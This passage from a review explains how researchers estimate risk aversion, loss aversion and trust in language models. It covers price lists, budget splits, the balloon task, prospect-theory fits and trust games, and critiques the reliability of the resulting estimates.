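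This works only if a model's ratings are connected to its choices, and related evidence is discouraging. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of four small open models by adding patterns derived from descriptions of personality, such as a thrill-seeker's. This clearly shifted the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons, but it clearly shifted their behaviour in risk-taking tasks in none of 40. The questionnaires covered personality and risky activities, so ratings of money might be more closely connected to choices.

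### Simulating survey respondents

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, used lists of gambles to test whether models could predict the choices of real people, drawing on survey data from Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing. They gave each respondent's age, gender, education, income and city to GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and told each model to answer as that person. They ran every choice three times and kept the majority answer, then estimated r for both the real and the simulated respondents.

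The last column of the table gives the number of choices in which the safer option has the higher expected value, counted from the published lists.

| City | Respondents | r, people | r, GPT-4o | r, o1-mini | Choices where the safer option pays more on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 1 of 9 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 | 1 of 9 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 2 of 10 |
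| Nanjing | 145 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 4 of 10 |

In every city, GPT-4o was more risk-averse than the people. For example, one Sydney gamble offered an even chance of 20 or 0.50, with an expected value of 10.25. At the average coefficients in the table, this gamble is worth about 7.30 to the people, 5.60 to o1-mini and 1.70 to GPT-4o.

Song and colleagues conclude that both GPT-4o and o1-mini are generally more risk-averse than people, but o1-mini was less so in Hong Kong. In three cities, o1-mini came closer to the human figure than GPT-4o did. In Dhaka, where all the respondents were taxi drivers, the two models did not differ significantly. The distribution of human coefficients varied by city, while the models' coefficients formed a similar bell shape everywhere. Song and colleagues interpret this as a generic risk attitude that does not reflect local differences.

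The lists may account for some of GPT-4o's apparent caution. Someone answering at random would take the safer option about half the time. A risk-neutral chooser would take it only once in nine choices on the Sydney and Hong Kong lists, so random answers there would look like strong risk aversion. On the Nanjing list, which is Holt and Laury's, random answers would look much closer to neutral. GPT-4o's apparent caution exceeded people's by the most in Sydney and Hong Kong, by less in Dhaka and by the least in Nanjing. The results for o1-mini do not follow this order, and four lists are too few to establish whether the lists explain the pattern.

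Song and colleagues also ran the Hong Kong and Nanjing simulations in Chinese, the language most of those respondents had answered in. The models' errors grew in all four comparisons. Most of the changes were small, but GPT-4o's coefficient for Nanjing rose from 0.36 to 0.95, compared with 0.13 for the human respondents. They suggest this happened because the models learned mostly from English text.

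These figures measure how cautious the models expect other people to be. A model could choose risky gambles when it answers for itself and still portray a Sydney resident as cautious. The prompt also included an instruction to compare expected values, which survey respondents may not do.

### Splitting a budget

Dividing a budget between risky assets gives more information about risk attitude than choosing between two gambles, because the answer is an amount rather than one of two options. In the usual version, the chooser has 100 points to spend on two assets, A and B. Only one will pay out, each with a 50% chance, and their prices change from round to round.

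Suppose a unit of A costs 1 point and a unit of B costs 2. A risk-neutral chooser spends all 100 points on A, for an even chance of 100 or nothing. A chooser who wants no risk buys 33.3 units of each. For choosers in between, the formula for r implies that the ratio of A to B should be 2^(1/r). An r of 1 gives 50 units of A and 25 of B, and an r of 0.5 gives about 67 and 17. Risk-seeking choosers also put everything into the cheaper asset, so the task cannot distinguish them from risk-neutral ones.

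Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this task to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The model made 25 decisions in each of 100 runs. The researchers repeated the exercise with money now or later, money for oneself or a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. They also recruited 347 people in the United States for comparison.

They mainly tested whether the model's choices were consistent enough to come from maximising any sensible utility function, using the generalised axiom of revealed preference. If someone picks one bundle when they could have afforded another, they prefer the first, so they should not later pick the second when the first would be cheaper. The axiom also covers longer chains of such preferences.

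For example, a chooser might buy 20 units of A and 40 of B when A costs 1 point and B costs 2. In the next round the prices are reversed, and the chooser buys 40 of A and 20 of B. The chooser spends 100 points each time, but the other round's bundle would have cost only 80, so the choices contradict each other. They are also wasteful, because both bundles offer the same even chance of 20 or 40. The consistency score is the largest share of the budget at which all contradictions disappear, here 0.80. A perfectly consistent chooser scores 1.

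In the risk task, GPT-3.5 averaged a score of 0.998 and the human participants 0.980, and 95 of the model's 100 runs contained no contradiction. GPT-3.5 also scored higher than people in the other three tasks. Random choices almost always fail this test, but someone who spends 50 points on each asset in every round without looking at the prices scores 1, because a chooser with an r of 1 would do exactly that. GPT-3.5, however, shifted points towards the cheaper asset.

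Chen and colleagues' estimates imply that GPT-3.5 would value a 50% chance of $20 at about $5.00, and people would value it at about $4.75. People had a higher r (0.67, against 0.51 for GPT-3.5), which alone would make them more cautious. But they also gave more weight to the better outcome (0.62, against 0.51), which nearly offsets the difference in r.

The model's estimates varied much less from run to run than people's did from person to person, partly because the runs came from one model at temperature 0. Raising the temperature increased the spread of some estimates without reducing consistency.

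Rewording the prices had a much larger effect. The original prompt stated how many units 1 point would buy. When Chen and colleagues instead stated how many points 1 unit would cost, the average score in the risk task fell from 0.998 to 0.901, and the model almost stopped responding to prices. When they replaced the free split with 11 ready-made options, the score fell to 0.843. People also became less consistent, but the drop was smaller. The researchers suspect that when the format is unfamiliar, the model falls back on common patterns, such as taking the midpoint of a range or the first or last option in a list. They did not estimate a risk attitude from the reworded versions because the choices were too inconsistent for an estimate to mean much. GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, and its scores are weak evidence about current models.

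### Pumping a balloon

In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, which the psychologist Carl Lejuez and colleagues introduced in 2002, the player pumps up an imaginary balloon. Each pump adds a point. The player can stop at any time and keep the points, but loses that balloon's points if it pops.

In one version, the chance of popping is 1 in 128 on the first pump, 1 in 127 on the second, and so on. The balloon survives k pumps with probability 1 − k/128, so a plan to stop after k pumps earns k × (1 − k/128) points on average. This average is highest at 64 pumps, where it is 32 points. A player who knew these odds and usually stopped much earlier would be risk-averse, but players do not know them, so the number of pumps also depends on how fragile they expect the balloon to be and what they learn when one pops.

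*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on seven psychology experiments, including the balloon task. The preprint covers 35 models and the later conference version covers 40, according to *CogBattery* (2026). Each model played 30 balloons of three types, which started with a 1 in 8, 1 in 32 or 1 in 128 chance of popping. Psychologists usually average the pumps on balloons that did not pop, but *CogBench* counts all attempts because some models never stopped pumping.

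In the balloon task, the models either took no risks or risked everything. Llama-2-70, an open model from Meta, and its version trained for chat behaved in opposite ways but earned the same score, because a player who never pumps the balloon and one who always pumps until it pops both end with nothing.

Such results probably do not reflect an attitude to risk. In the example prompt, the model must answer 1 to skip or 0 to inflate, and the models ran at temperature 0 with output limited to one token. A model with a slight bias toward the digit 1 would therefore skip every time and look extremely cautious. Coda-Forno and colleagues see the pattern as a sign that models struggled to understand the risks.

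They also found that open models took fewer risks than proprietary ones, the reverse of what many people expected. This result is hard to generalise because the preprint's sample contains only six proprietary models, and 24 of the 29 open ones are versions of Llama 2. The analysis accounted for some models being related, but this cannot make up for the lack of variety in the sample.

A successor from November 2026, *mini-psych-agent* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), turned 25 psychology tasks into interactive programs and ran the newer models GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash on them without extended reasoning. In the balloon task, people attempted an average of 36.7 pumps per balloon. The models averaged between 1.5 and 5.3, depending on the model and how much of the earlier play it was allowed to see. People popped about a third of their balloons and the models at most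 4%. Based on these figures, people kept roughly 27 points per balloon and the model that pumped most kept about 5.

The models were also cautious in the Columbia Card Task, where the player turns over cards to gain points until they choose to stop or turn over a losing card, which subtracts points. The player knows how many losing cards there are and how large the gains and losses are. People tried to turn over about 5 cards per round, and the models between 0.6 and 1.8. People earned 32 points per round, while the models' averages ranged from −3 to 38, so at least one model outscored people despite its caution.

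### Why two methods give two attitudes

Different methods can give very different results for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues offered its three sizes a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, a made-up currency, and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. All three had certainty equivalents within half a token of the risk-neutral value of 10, in line with a drift towards neutrality among newer models. But in the experiments by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna stopped inflating its balloons almost at once. The model versions and settings may differ between the studies, but the tasks also make different demands.

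One difference between the tasks is that a price list states the odds and the balloon task does not. With a price list, a model can multiply 20 by 0.5, compare the result with the sure amount and answer correctly without any attitude to risk. In the balloon task, a player has to pump further to find out how much a balloon can take. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, the models pumped about as much on late balloons as on early ones, even though very few had popped.

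The balloon task also asks for a new decision at every pump, which magnifies small tendencies. A model that pumps in five out of six decisions, and so stops 17% of the time, averages about 5 pumps. To average 36.7, it would have to stop less than 3% of the time. The model therefore looks extremely cautious, although the same rate of bold choices on a price list could look like risk-seeking. A person who has decided to pump about 40 times does not reconsider at every step. Asking a model for its number of pumps in advance would remove this effect. The bomb risk game does this by asking the player how many of 100 boxes to open.

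Betting tasks can instead make a model look risk-seeking. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, the player guesses which of two colours of box hides a token and stakes part of their points on the guess. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that two models, one from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek, staked around 90% of their points whatever the odds, while people staked more as the odds improved. The study describes this as a strong tendency to take risks. But whenever a guess is more likely to be right than wrong, each extra point staked raises the expected winnings, so a risk-neutral player would bet the maximum. Such a player could look risk-seeking in this task and risk-neutral on a price list, even though its attitude to risk was the same in both.

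People's results also depend on the method. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a finding by the psychologist Renato Frey and others that a general tendency only partly explains how much risk people take in different domains. The Kocielnik team's own experiment suggests that risk-taking in small language models depends even more on the task. They derived a pattern of internal activity from a model's bolder choices in either the balloon or the card task. Adding this pattern made the model bolder in that task, but only 7% of the effect carried over to the other task. If one internal setting controlled the model's caution in both tasks, far more of the effect should have carried over.

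Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, present evidence for a more general trait. They had six models steer a drone, triage patients and invest money, and measured how boldly each acted at a given level of perceived risk. Five kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. However, all three tasks used the same procedure: the model first rated the danger and then picked an action from a graded scale. The stable ranking is therefore compatible with the large gap between results from price-list and balloon tasks, which use different procedures.

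## Loss aversion: whether losses count more than gains

A price list such as Holt and Laury's contains only prizes of different sizes. When a gamble can also lose money, people often turn it down even though its average payoff is positive. Prospect theory explains this by giving losses more weight than equal gains, and the ratio of the two weights is called lambda. Estimates of lambda for language models range from 0.01, which would mean that a model practically ignores losses, to 4. Much of this spread comes from differences in how researchers estimate lambda. Psychologists also disagree about the human value, so it is unclear what lambda a human-like model would have.

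### Loss aversion, risk aversion and status quo bias

Someone who takes a sure 8 dollars over a 50% chance of 20 dollars is risk-averse. This choice doesn't show whether they are also loss-averse, because they can't lose money with either option.

A coin flip that wins 6 dollars or loses 5 earns 50 cents on average, so refusing it fits the definition of risk aversion. To test whether the possible loss is the reason for refusing, an experimenter can add 5 dollars to every outcome. The choice is then between a sure 5 dollars and an even chance of 11 dollars or nothing. A person who takes this gamble but refuses the original flip is reacting to the loss, since the uncertainty is the same in both.

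Status quo bias is a preference for leaving things as they are. Suppose a person already holds a ticket for the same flip and can return it for free. A strongly loss-averse person would return it, while someone with status quo bias would keep it, even though they would have declined the ticket if offered it. Coin-flip experiments usually offer a gamble to people who do not already have it, so a refusal could come from either loss aversion or status quo bias.

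Loss aversion is a common explanation for status quo bias, because the drawbacks of a change count as losses and so weigh more than its benefits, which count as gains. Collins (2019) points out several other explanations, including inertia, in *The case against loss aversion*.

Language models show a marked status quo bias when asked whether to proceed with a plan. University of Waterloo researchers sent 11 models nearly 55,000 prompts about vehicles, recipes, home heating and climate-related policy (*AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change*, 2026). The models said yes about 70% of the time if the plan was already in place and about 34% of the time if it was new. A general habit of agreeing cannot explain the gap, because it would raise both figures. The models also recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than to users in Canada, but in both countries less often than people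 buy them.

None of this measures lambda. It may be reasonable to favor an existing plan somewhat, since abandoning it has drawbacks and somebody had reasons for adopting it. But a model that tends to reject new plans might also reject a coin flip it is offered, and an experimenter who saw only the refusal could mistake it for loss aversion.

### Estimating lambda from coin flips

The simplest method is a list of coin flips with a fixed prize and a growing loss. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave such a list to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Every flip paid 6 dollars on tails. The loss on heads started at 2 dollars and rose a dollar at a time. Each model could accept a flip, or refuse it and receive nothing.

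If each dollar is worth as much as the last, a flip is attractive when

0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × lambda × loss > 0

or, more simply, when lambda is below 6 divided by the loss. Suppose a chooser accepts the flip that can lose 4 dollars and refuses the one that can lose 5. The acceptance puts lambda below 6/4 = 1.5, and the refusal puts it above 6/5 = 1.2. Yechiam and Tarabeih take the midpoint:

lambda = (6/5 + 6/4) / 2 = 1.35

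The assumption about the value of a dollar has little effect on the limits, which would be 1.17 and 1.43 with Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88. Probability weighting has no effect if a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of losing have the same weight.

The one-dollar steps cause more trouble, because they are coarse in the range where many language models score. Someone who maximises expected value gives losses no extra weight. They accept a possible loss of 5 dollars, refuse a loss of 7, and are indifferent at 6. The formula gives them (6/6 + 6/5) / 2 = 1.10 if they refuse the even bet at 6, and (6/7 + 6/6) / 2 = 0.93 if they accept it.

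GPT-4o's average score was 1.09 when the prompt contained no research on loss aversion for it to copy. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this a very minor bias towards loss aversion. Someone who weighs gains and losses equally and turns down even bets would get almost exactly the same score.

### The dispute about people

Tversky and Kahneman's loss aversion estimate of 2.25 was long the standard figure. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.96, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. The articles came from economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields, and few features of their design were strongly related to the size of the estimate.

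Other reviews found weaker loss aversion. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart estimated lambda at 1.31 from 17 studies of gambles that could win or lose money. Yechiam and Zeif reanalyzed the data behind the 1.96, using only gambles with gains and losses of equal size, presented in no particular order. For these, lambda was 1.07, which did not differ significantly from 1. Yechiam and Tarabeih cite all three meta-analyses, and Yechiam has questioned loss aversion for years. A fourth review, of consumers' choices between brands, found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model, according to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024).

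These differences are large in practice. If each additional dollar counts as much as the last, a person facing an even chance of losing $100 would demand a possible win of about $225 under the classic estimate, $196 or $131 under the next two, and $107 under the lowest.

Restricting gains and losses to the same range can greatly change the estimate of lambda. If an experiment combines gains of up to 40 dollars with losses of up to 20, a participant who accepts the better half of the gambles, without any fixed view of what a loss is worth, will have an estimated lambda of about 2. If gains and losses both go up to 20 dollars, the same behaviour gives a lambda of about 1. A model's lambda should therefore be compared with people's only if both faced the same list of gambles, though the example does not prove that the higher human estimates are artefacts.

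### An early test with GPT-4

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, tried to fit prospect theory to nine language models. They adapted a task from Tversky and Kahneman that compares a gamble with seven sure amounts. Before fitting the theory, they checked each model's answers for contradictions, such as accepting a sure 40 dollars in place of a gamble but rejecting a sure 50 in place of the same one. A model passed if more than 80% of its answers were free of contradictions. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1, Gemini 1.0 Pro and four open models failed.

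Both models that passed were less loss-averse than Tversky and Kahneman's students. They differed on gambles in which every outcome was a loss. GPT-4 Turbo was risk-seeking, as people tend to be, while GPT-4 was risk-averse. GPT-4 Turbo also handled losses less reliably, and sometimes made riskier choices than the strategy it had just stated called for. The prompt included the gamble's expected value, so a model could base its choice on that without calculating it, which may have brought both models closer to neutrality.

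Ross and colleagues then tried to change GPT-4's loss aversion. Telling it to be loss-averse, or not to be, had little effect or an unexpected one. A single worked example shifted its choices in the intended direction, but with two examples, one about a gain and one about a loss, GPT-4 seemed to mix them up. Its advice to senior citizens was less loss-averse than its advice to teenagers or middle-aged people.

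All nine models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The consistency check is still useful because, without it, Ross and colleagues could have reported a lambda for each of the seven models that failed, and those values would have looked no different from the lambdas of the two that passed.

### Seven models, from 0.01 to 4.0

Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested seven newer models on the 35 lotteries described earlier. The lotteries come from a study of Vietnamese households by Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen, who estimated human lambda at 2.63. Only seven of the 35 lotteries include a possible loss, so almost all the information about lambda comes from those seven.

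In each lottery, option K is safer and option U is riskier. In the first lottery with a possible loss, K offers an even chance of winning 25 or losing 4, and U an even chance of winning 30 or losing 21. The second lottery lowers K's prize to 4 and leaves U unchanged. If every dollar counts equally, U is the better choice when lambda is below the extra gain divided by the extra loss. This threshold is (30 − 25) / (21 − 4) = 0.29 in the first lottery and (30 − 4) / (21 − 4) = 1.53 in the second. The remaining five lotteries have higher thresholds. A perfectly consistent chooser with a lambda of 0.3 would therefore make the same seven choices as one with a lambda of 1.5.

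Language models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the shares of K and U over 256 runs give the fitting program more detailed data than single answers would. But Wang and colleagues' formula assumes a fixed relation between the difference in value and the share of choices. If a model's choices vary more than the formula predicts, the program can fit the extra variation only by changing the exponent, lambda or γ.

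Wang and colleagues therefore apply two tests of fit. The first is the average gap between the predicted and the actual share of K choices, which should be no more than 20 percentage points. The second is a version of R²:

R² = 1 − (log-likelihood under prospect theory) / (log-likelihood under random choice)

The score is 0 if the theory predicts no better than a coin toss and 1 if it predicts perfectly. Wang and colleagues require a score of at least 0.10, which is low.

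| Model | Lambda | Average gap, percentage points | R² | Passes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 33.2 | 0.09 | No |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 15.5 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 4.7 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.91 | 25.7 | 0.07 | No |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.21 | 16.1 | 0.23 | Yes |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.00 | 11.5 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.50 | 13.4 | 0.23 | Yes |

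Qwen2.5-14B has the most humanlike lambda of the models, but it fails both tests. Someone judging by lambda alone might pick it as the best stand-in for a person.

A model that passes the fit test may still have an unreliable estimate of lambda. Two of the five passing models have a lambda of either 0.01 or 4.00, which appear to be the limits of the range that the program searched. The other three have values inside that range, at 0.57, 1.21 and 1.50. A model can also pass because of choices that lambda does not affect, since 28 of the 35 lotteries involve no losses.

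### Why lambda needs a good fit

Lambda, the weight on losses in the formula, summarises how a chooser compares gains with losses if they choose roughly as the formula describes. But the program returns the value that best fits their answers even if they choose in some other way, and that value may then have nothing to do with losses.

A model that ignored the amounts and always answered U would get a lambda of 0.01, the lowest value the program can report. In all seven lotteries with losses, U has both the larger possible win and the larger possible loss, so lowering lambda always makes U more attractive. A model that always answered K would get the highest value available. The first model would appear indifferent to losses and the second extremely averse to them, though they would differ only in which letter they preferred. Wang and colleagues put the lotteries in random order, but K was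 always the label of the safer option, so their design does not rule out this explanation for the extreme values.

A lambda from a badly fitting formula is also useless for predicting choices. Qwen2.5-14B's lambda of 1.91 suggests that it would refuse a coin flip to win 150 dollars or lose 100. But the formula that produced this value misses the model's actual choice shares by an average of 26 percentage points, even on the lotteries it was fitted to.

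Wang and colleagues used bootstrapping, simulating new data from the fitted formula to see how much the estimates would vary, and obtained a 95% interval of 1.80 to 2.01 for Qwen2.5-14B. The interval is narrow because there were many runs. Bootstrapping doesn't resolve the problem with the formula, because it assumes that the formula is right, which the tests of fit call into question.

### Words in place of numbers

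Outside a laboratory, people more often say that something is "likely" than that it has a 70% chance. Wang and colleagues tested whether lambda stays the same when probabilities are given in words instead of numbers. They first estimated the probability that each model attached to 14 expressions such as "likely". The model chose between, for example, a "likely" win of 100 dollars and a stated chance of winning 100 dollars. The estimate was the stated chance at which the model picked each option half the time. For "likely", it was 65% for Qwen2.5-32B, 42% for Llama-3.1-8B and 5% for Qwen2.5-7B. People put it at about 80%.

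They then replaced probabilities in the lotteries with pairs of expressions chosen for each model, and estimated lambda again for the five open models.

| Model | Numbers only | Words in K, lotteries without losses | Words in K, all lotteries | Words in U | Words in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.26 | 0.27 |
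| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.91 | 1.92 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 2.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.21 | 1.34 | 0.95 | 2.01 | 1.82 |

Qwen2.5-7B's lambda goes from one end of the range to the other. Its first jump is especially odd, because in that round only the lotteries without losses contained words, and the seven lotteries that measure lambda had not changed.

Lambda hardly affected the predictions in that round, so the estimate of 4.00 is not evidence that the model had suddenly become more averse to losses. The fitted exponent was 0.01, and any amount raised to that power is close to 1, so losing 21 dollars counts for practically the same as losing 4. The 95% interval for lambda ran from 0.01 to 4.00, the whole range, and R² was zero.

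Qwen2.5-32B is a more serious case, since its fit was among the best with numbers. Its lambda ranged from 0.95, or roughly no loss aversion, to 2.01, slightly above the human mean of 1.96 in the highest of the three meta-analyses. The choice of words may explain part of this range. For this model, Wang and colleagues replaced 10% and 90% with "somewhat likely" and "almost certain". The model's own estimates for these phrases, rescaled to add up to 100%, were about 32% and 68%. The fit takes this into account, but the model was no longer choosing between the same lotteries. The two highest lambda values also come from rounds in which the average gap was above 20 percentage points, so they fail the test of fit that the original value passed.

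Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should check the fit and its stability across wordings before they interpret lambda as a preference. Their results support this conclusion more firmly than they support any particular value of lambda.

### Rating a gain and rating a loss

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg used the separate rating and choice tasks described earlier to test whether losses count more than gains. They ran the main experiments in June 2026, and the paper dates from that October.

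Marks and Vollberg tested one base model, Llama 3.1 405B, and nine post-trained models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5. In the rating task, they asked each model to imagine guessing between two shapes, with a 50% chance of winning or losing a stated sum between 20 pence and 12 pounds. The model then rated how that win or loss would feel, from −50 to +50. Marks and Vollberg treat these ratings as self-reports, not as evidence that the models feel anything.

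When each prompt contained only one sum, the models' ratings rose steeply for tiny amounts and then flattened. The fitted exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37, far below the 0.88 that Tversky and Kahneman inferred from people's choices. On the fitted curve, GPT-4o mini rates a win of 20 pence at about 46 out of 50, so its rating can rise by only about 4 more points as the win grows to 12 pounds.

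Eight of the nine post-trained models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, rating a one-pound win at about +38 and a one-pound loss at about −13. The exception, Llama 3.1 70B, rated losses slightly more strongly for amounts below about 2 pounds and gains more strongly above that. People who did a similar task rated gains and losses about equally. Marks and Vollberg call the models' pattern "silicon gain amplification".

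The base model showed the same pattern, with an average of +41 for winning 5 pounds and −32 for losing 5, so the pattern may not come from post-training, which rewards agreeable, positive answers. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the models may have learned it from human language, which uses positive emotion words more often than negative ones. They regard this evidence as preliminary. The provider withdrew the base model before the main experiments, so its data come from an earlier prompt that did not state the 50% chance.

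### What happens when a model can compare

Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated all 40 sums in a single prompt. Their ratings became nearly proportional to the money, with exponents between 0.87 and 0.98. GPT-5 nano now rated gains and losses equally, while Kimi K2.5 rated small losses somewhat more strongly than small gains.

In 25 of its 30 runs, GPT-5 nano repeated the amount, rounded to a whole number, answering +12 for winning 12 pounds and −12 for losing 12. This hardly seems a more considered judgement of how money feels. Listing 40 sums next to a numerical scale makes it easy to copy the numbers.

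An intermediate version of the task is better evidence that comparison itself matters. The models again rated one sum at a time, but could see their earlier ratings. The exponents rose from 0.16–0.20 without earlier ratings in view to 0.34–0.56 with them. A second experiment, about rises and falls in a stock price, produced the same progression. In that experiment, the stronger ratings for gains appeared only when the models saw one price change at a time.

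The same model can appear to weigh gains far more heavily than losses, or about equally, depending on whether it is shown one amount or forty. These comparisons included only two models, both chosen in advance as the focus of the study.

### What the same models choose

The choice task had 90 questions per run. A third offered a choice between a guaranteed zero and a coin flip that could win or lose money, and the rest involved only gains or only losses. The fitted formula included a parameter for how erratic a model's choices are, which Wang and colleagues' did not. The table gives the rating of a single pound from the fitted curves, next to lambda from the choices that combined a gain and a loss. R² measures how well prospect theory fits all the choices, here compared with a baseline that uses only the overall rate of taking the gamble, so the figures are not comparable with Wang and colleagues'.

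| Model | Winning £1 | Losing £1 | Lambda in choices | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | +26.7 | −23.0 | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | +14.0 | −12.7 | 1.08 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +37.7 | −13.4 | 1.04 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4.3 | +27.8 | −21.3 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +18.4 | −15.3 | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +25.0 | −17.2 | 1.19 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +22.0 | −23.3 | 1.03 | 0.25 |
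| GPT-4o mini | +47.9 | −29.8 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +24.7 | −8.0 | 1.59 | −0.13 |

Lambda ranges from 0.88 to 1.59, but the theory fits the models at both ends badly. Llama 4 Maverick's R² is negative, and no formula based on money fits its choices well. It took the gamble 32% of the time when gambling was the better option on average, and 23% of the time when gambling was worse. For the five models with an R² above 0.6, lambda is between 1.03 and 1.08.

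These five models mostly followed expected value. They took the gamble in at least 94% of the cases where it paid more on average, and in at most 10% of those where it paid less. When the two options were equal, they usually took the sure amount, which can by itself raise lambda slightly above 1, as it does with Yechiam and Tarabeih's coin flips. In the stock-price experiment, several sets of choices were almost perfectly predictable, and the models never bought a stock whose possible gain equalled its possible loss. The program returned a lambda of about 1.11 for these sets. Marks and Vollberg label these values uninterpretable, because any lambda slightly above 1 would produce the same choices.

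Choosing by the ratings would have led to very different decisions. On Gemini 3 Flash's fitted curves, winning 1 pound rates +38 and losing 12 pounds rates −32. A model that chose by these ratings would accept an even chance of the two, losing 5.50 pounds on average. In its actual choices, Gemini 3 Flash weighted losses and gains almost equally, with a lambda of 1.04.

Marks and Vollberg also formally tested whether a model's own ratings predict its choices better than the amounts of money do. The ratings did better only when Kimi K2.5 could see its previous answers, and even then a version of prospect theory fitted separately to each run beat them. This makes it harder to use ratings to find out why a model is cautious. But it does not show that models hold two separate sets of values, because a choice involves comparing two options, unlike an isolated rating. Ratings and choices agreed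 more closely once the models could compare outcomes.

### The claim that models are loss-averse

If "loss-averse" means that a loss weighs about twice as much as an equal gain, the evidence is against the claim that language models are loss-averse. In the two studies that report a lambda for each model, only two values are above 1.6. Qwen2.5-14B's comes from a model that failed a test of fit, and GPT-5-Mini's is at the limit of the search range. The values that jumped to 2 or more when words replaced numbers are no more reliable.

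A weaker claim, that models give losses slightly more weight than gains, is harder to settle. Eight of Marks and Vollberg's nine lambdas are above 1, but a reluctance to take even bets would be enough to explain most of them. The best evidence of loss aversion beyond that reluctance comes from Kimi K2.5, whose lambda was 1.28 (95% interval 1.19 to 1.39) when it saw all the gambles in one prompt. GPT-5 nano's lambda was 1.01 under the same condition, so seeing the gambles together does not make every model loss-averse.

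The instructions may account for some of the disagreement between studies. Wang and colleagues told Gemini-2.5-Flash not to calculate expected values and obtained a lambda of 1.50. Marks and Vollberg did not give this instruction and obtained 1.04 for the later Gemini 3 Flash. Perhaps models show more loss aversion when they cannot calculate, which would fit other differences between conversational and reasoning models, or perhaps the newer Gemini is different. Seven lotteries that barely separate a lambda of 1 from one of 1.5 are weak evidence for either explanation. A simple test would be to give one model the same coin flips with and without the instruction not to calculate.

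Whether models are less loss-averse than people depends on which human estimate is used for comparison. A lambda of 1.05 is far below the 1.96 of Brown, Imai and colleagues, but almost the same as the 1.07 that Yechiam and Zeif found for gambles with equal gains and losses. The sums in Marks and Vollberg's experiment were also small, and people tend to be less loss-averse when little is at stake. It would not seem unusual for a person to turn down an even chance of winning or losing 2 pounds but accept when the prize rose to 2.50.

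## Trust: how much models send to a partner

In the trust game, a player sends money to another player, who may keep it, so the return depends on that player's choice rather than on chance, as it would in a gamble. Economists use the amount sent as a measure of trust, though generosity or habit can produce the same amount. Researchers began to run such games on language models in 2022, and by 2024 they had found that many models sent a stranger about half of their money, close to what people send on average. Companies have since replaced all the models in these early studies.

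Trust here means a model's behaviour towards a partner, not people's trust in AI. Sending money to a stranger does not show that people can rely on the model. *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively than humans* (2024), a University of Michigan School of Information press statement about one of these studies, nevertheless suggests that the results should increase people's trust in AI for certain tasks.

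### Five dollars that become fifteen

The game comes from *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995). A sender and a receiver, anonymous to each other, start with 10 dollars each. The sender passes on any part of the 10 dollars, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return. If the sender passes 5 dollars, the receiver gets 15. If the receiver then returns 7, the sender ends with 5 + 7 = 12 dollars and the receiver with 10 + 8 = 18, so both gain. If the receiver returns nothing, the sender ends with 5 dollars and the receiver with 25.

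Purely selfish players would send nothing in a single round. The receiver moves last and loses money by returning any. Since the players are anonymous and never meet again, the receiver can't earn a good reputation by returning money or be punished for keeping it. A selfish sender who expects the receiver to keep everything holds on to the 10 dollars. Both players then end with 10 dollars, although they could have had 20 each if the sender had passed everything and the receiver had returned 20 of the 30.

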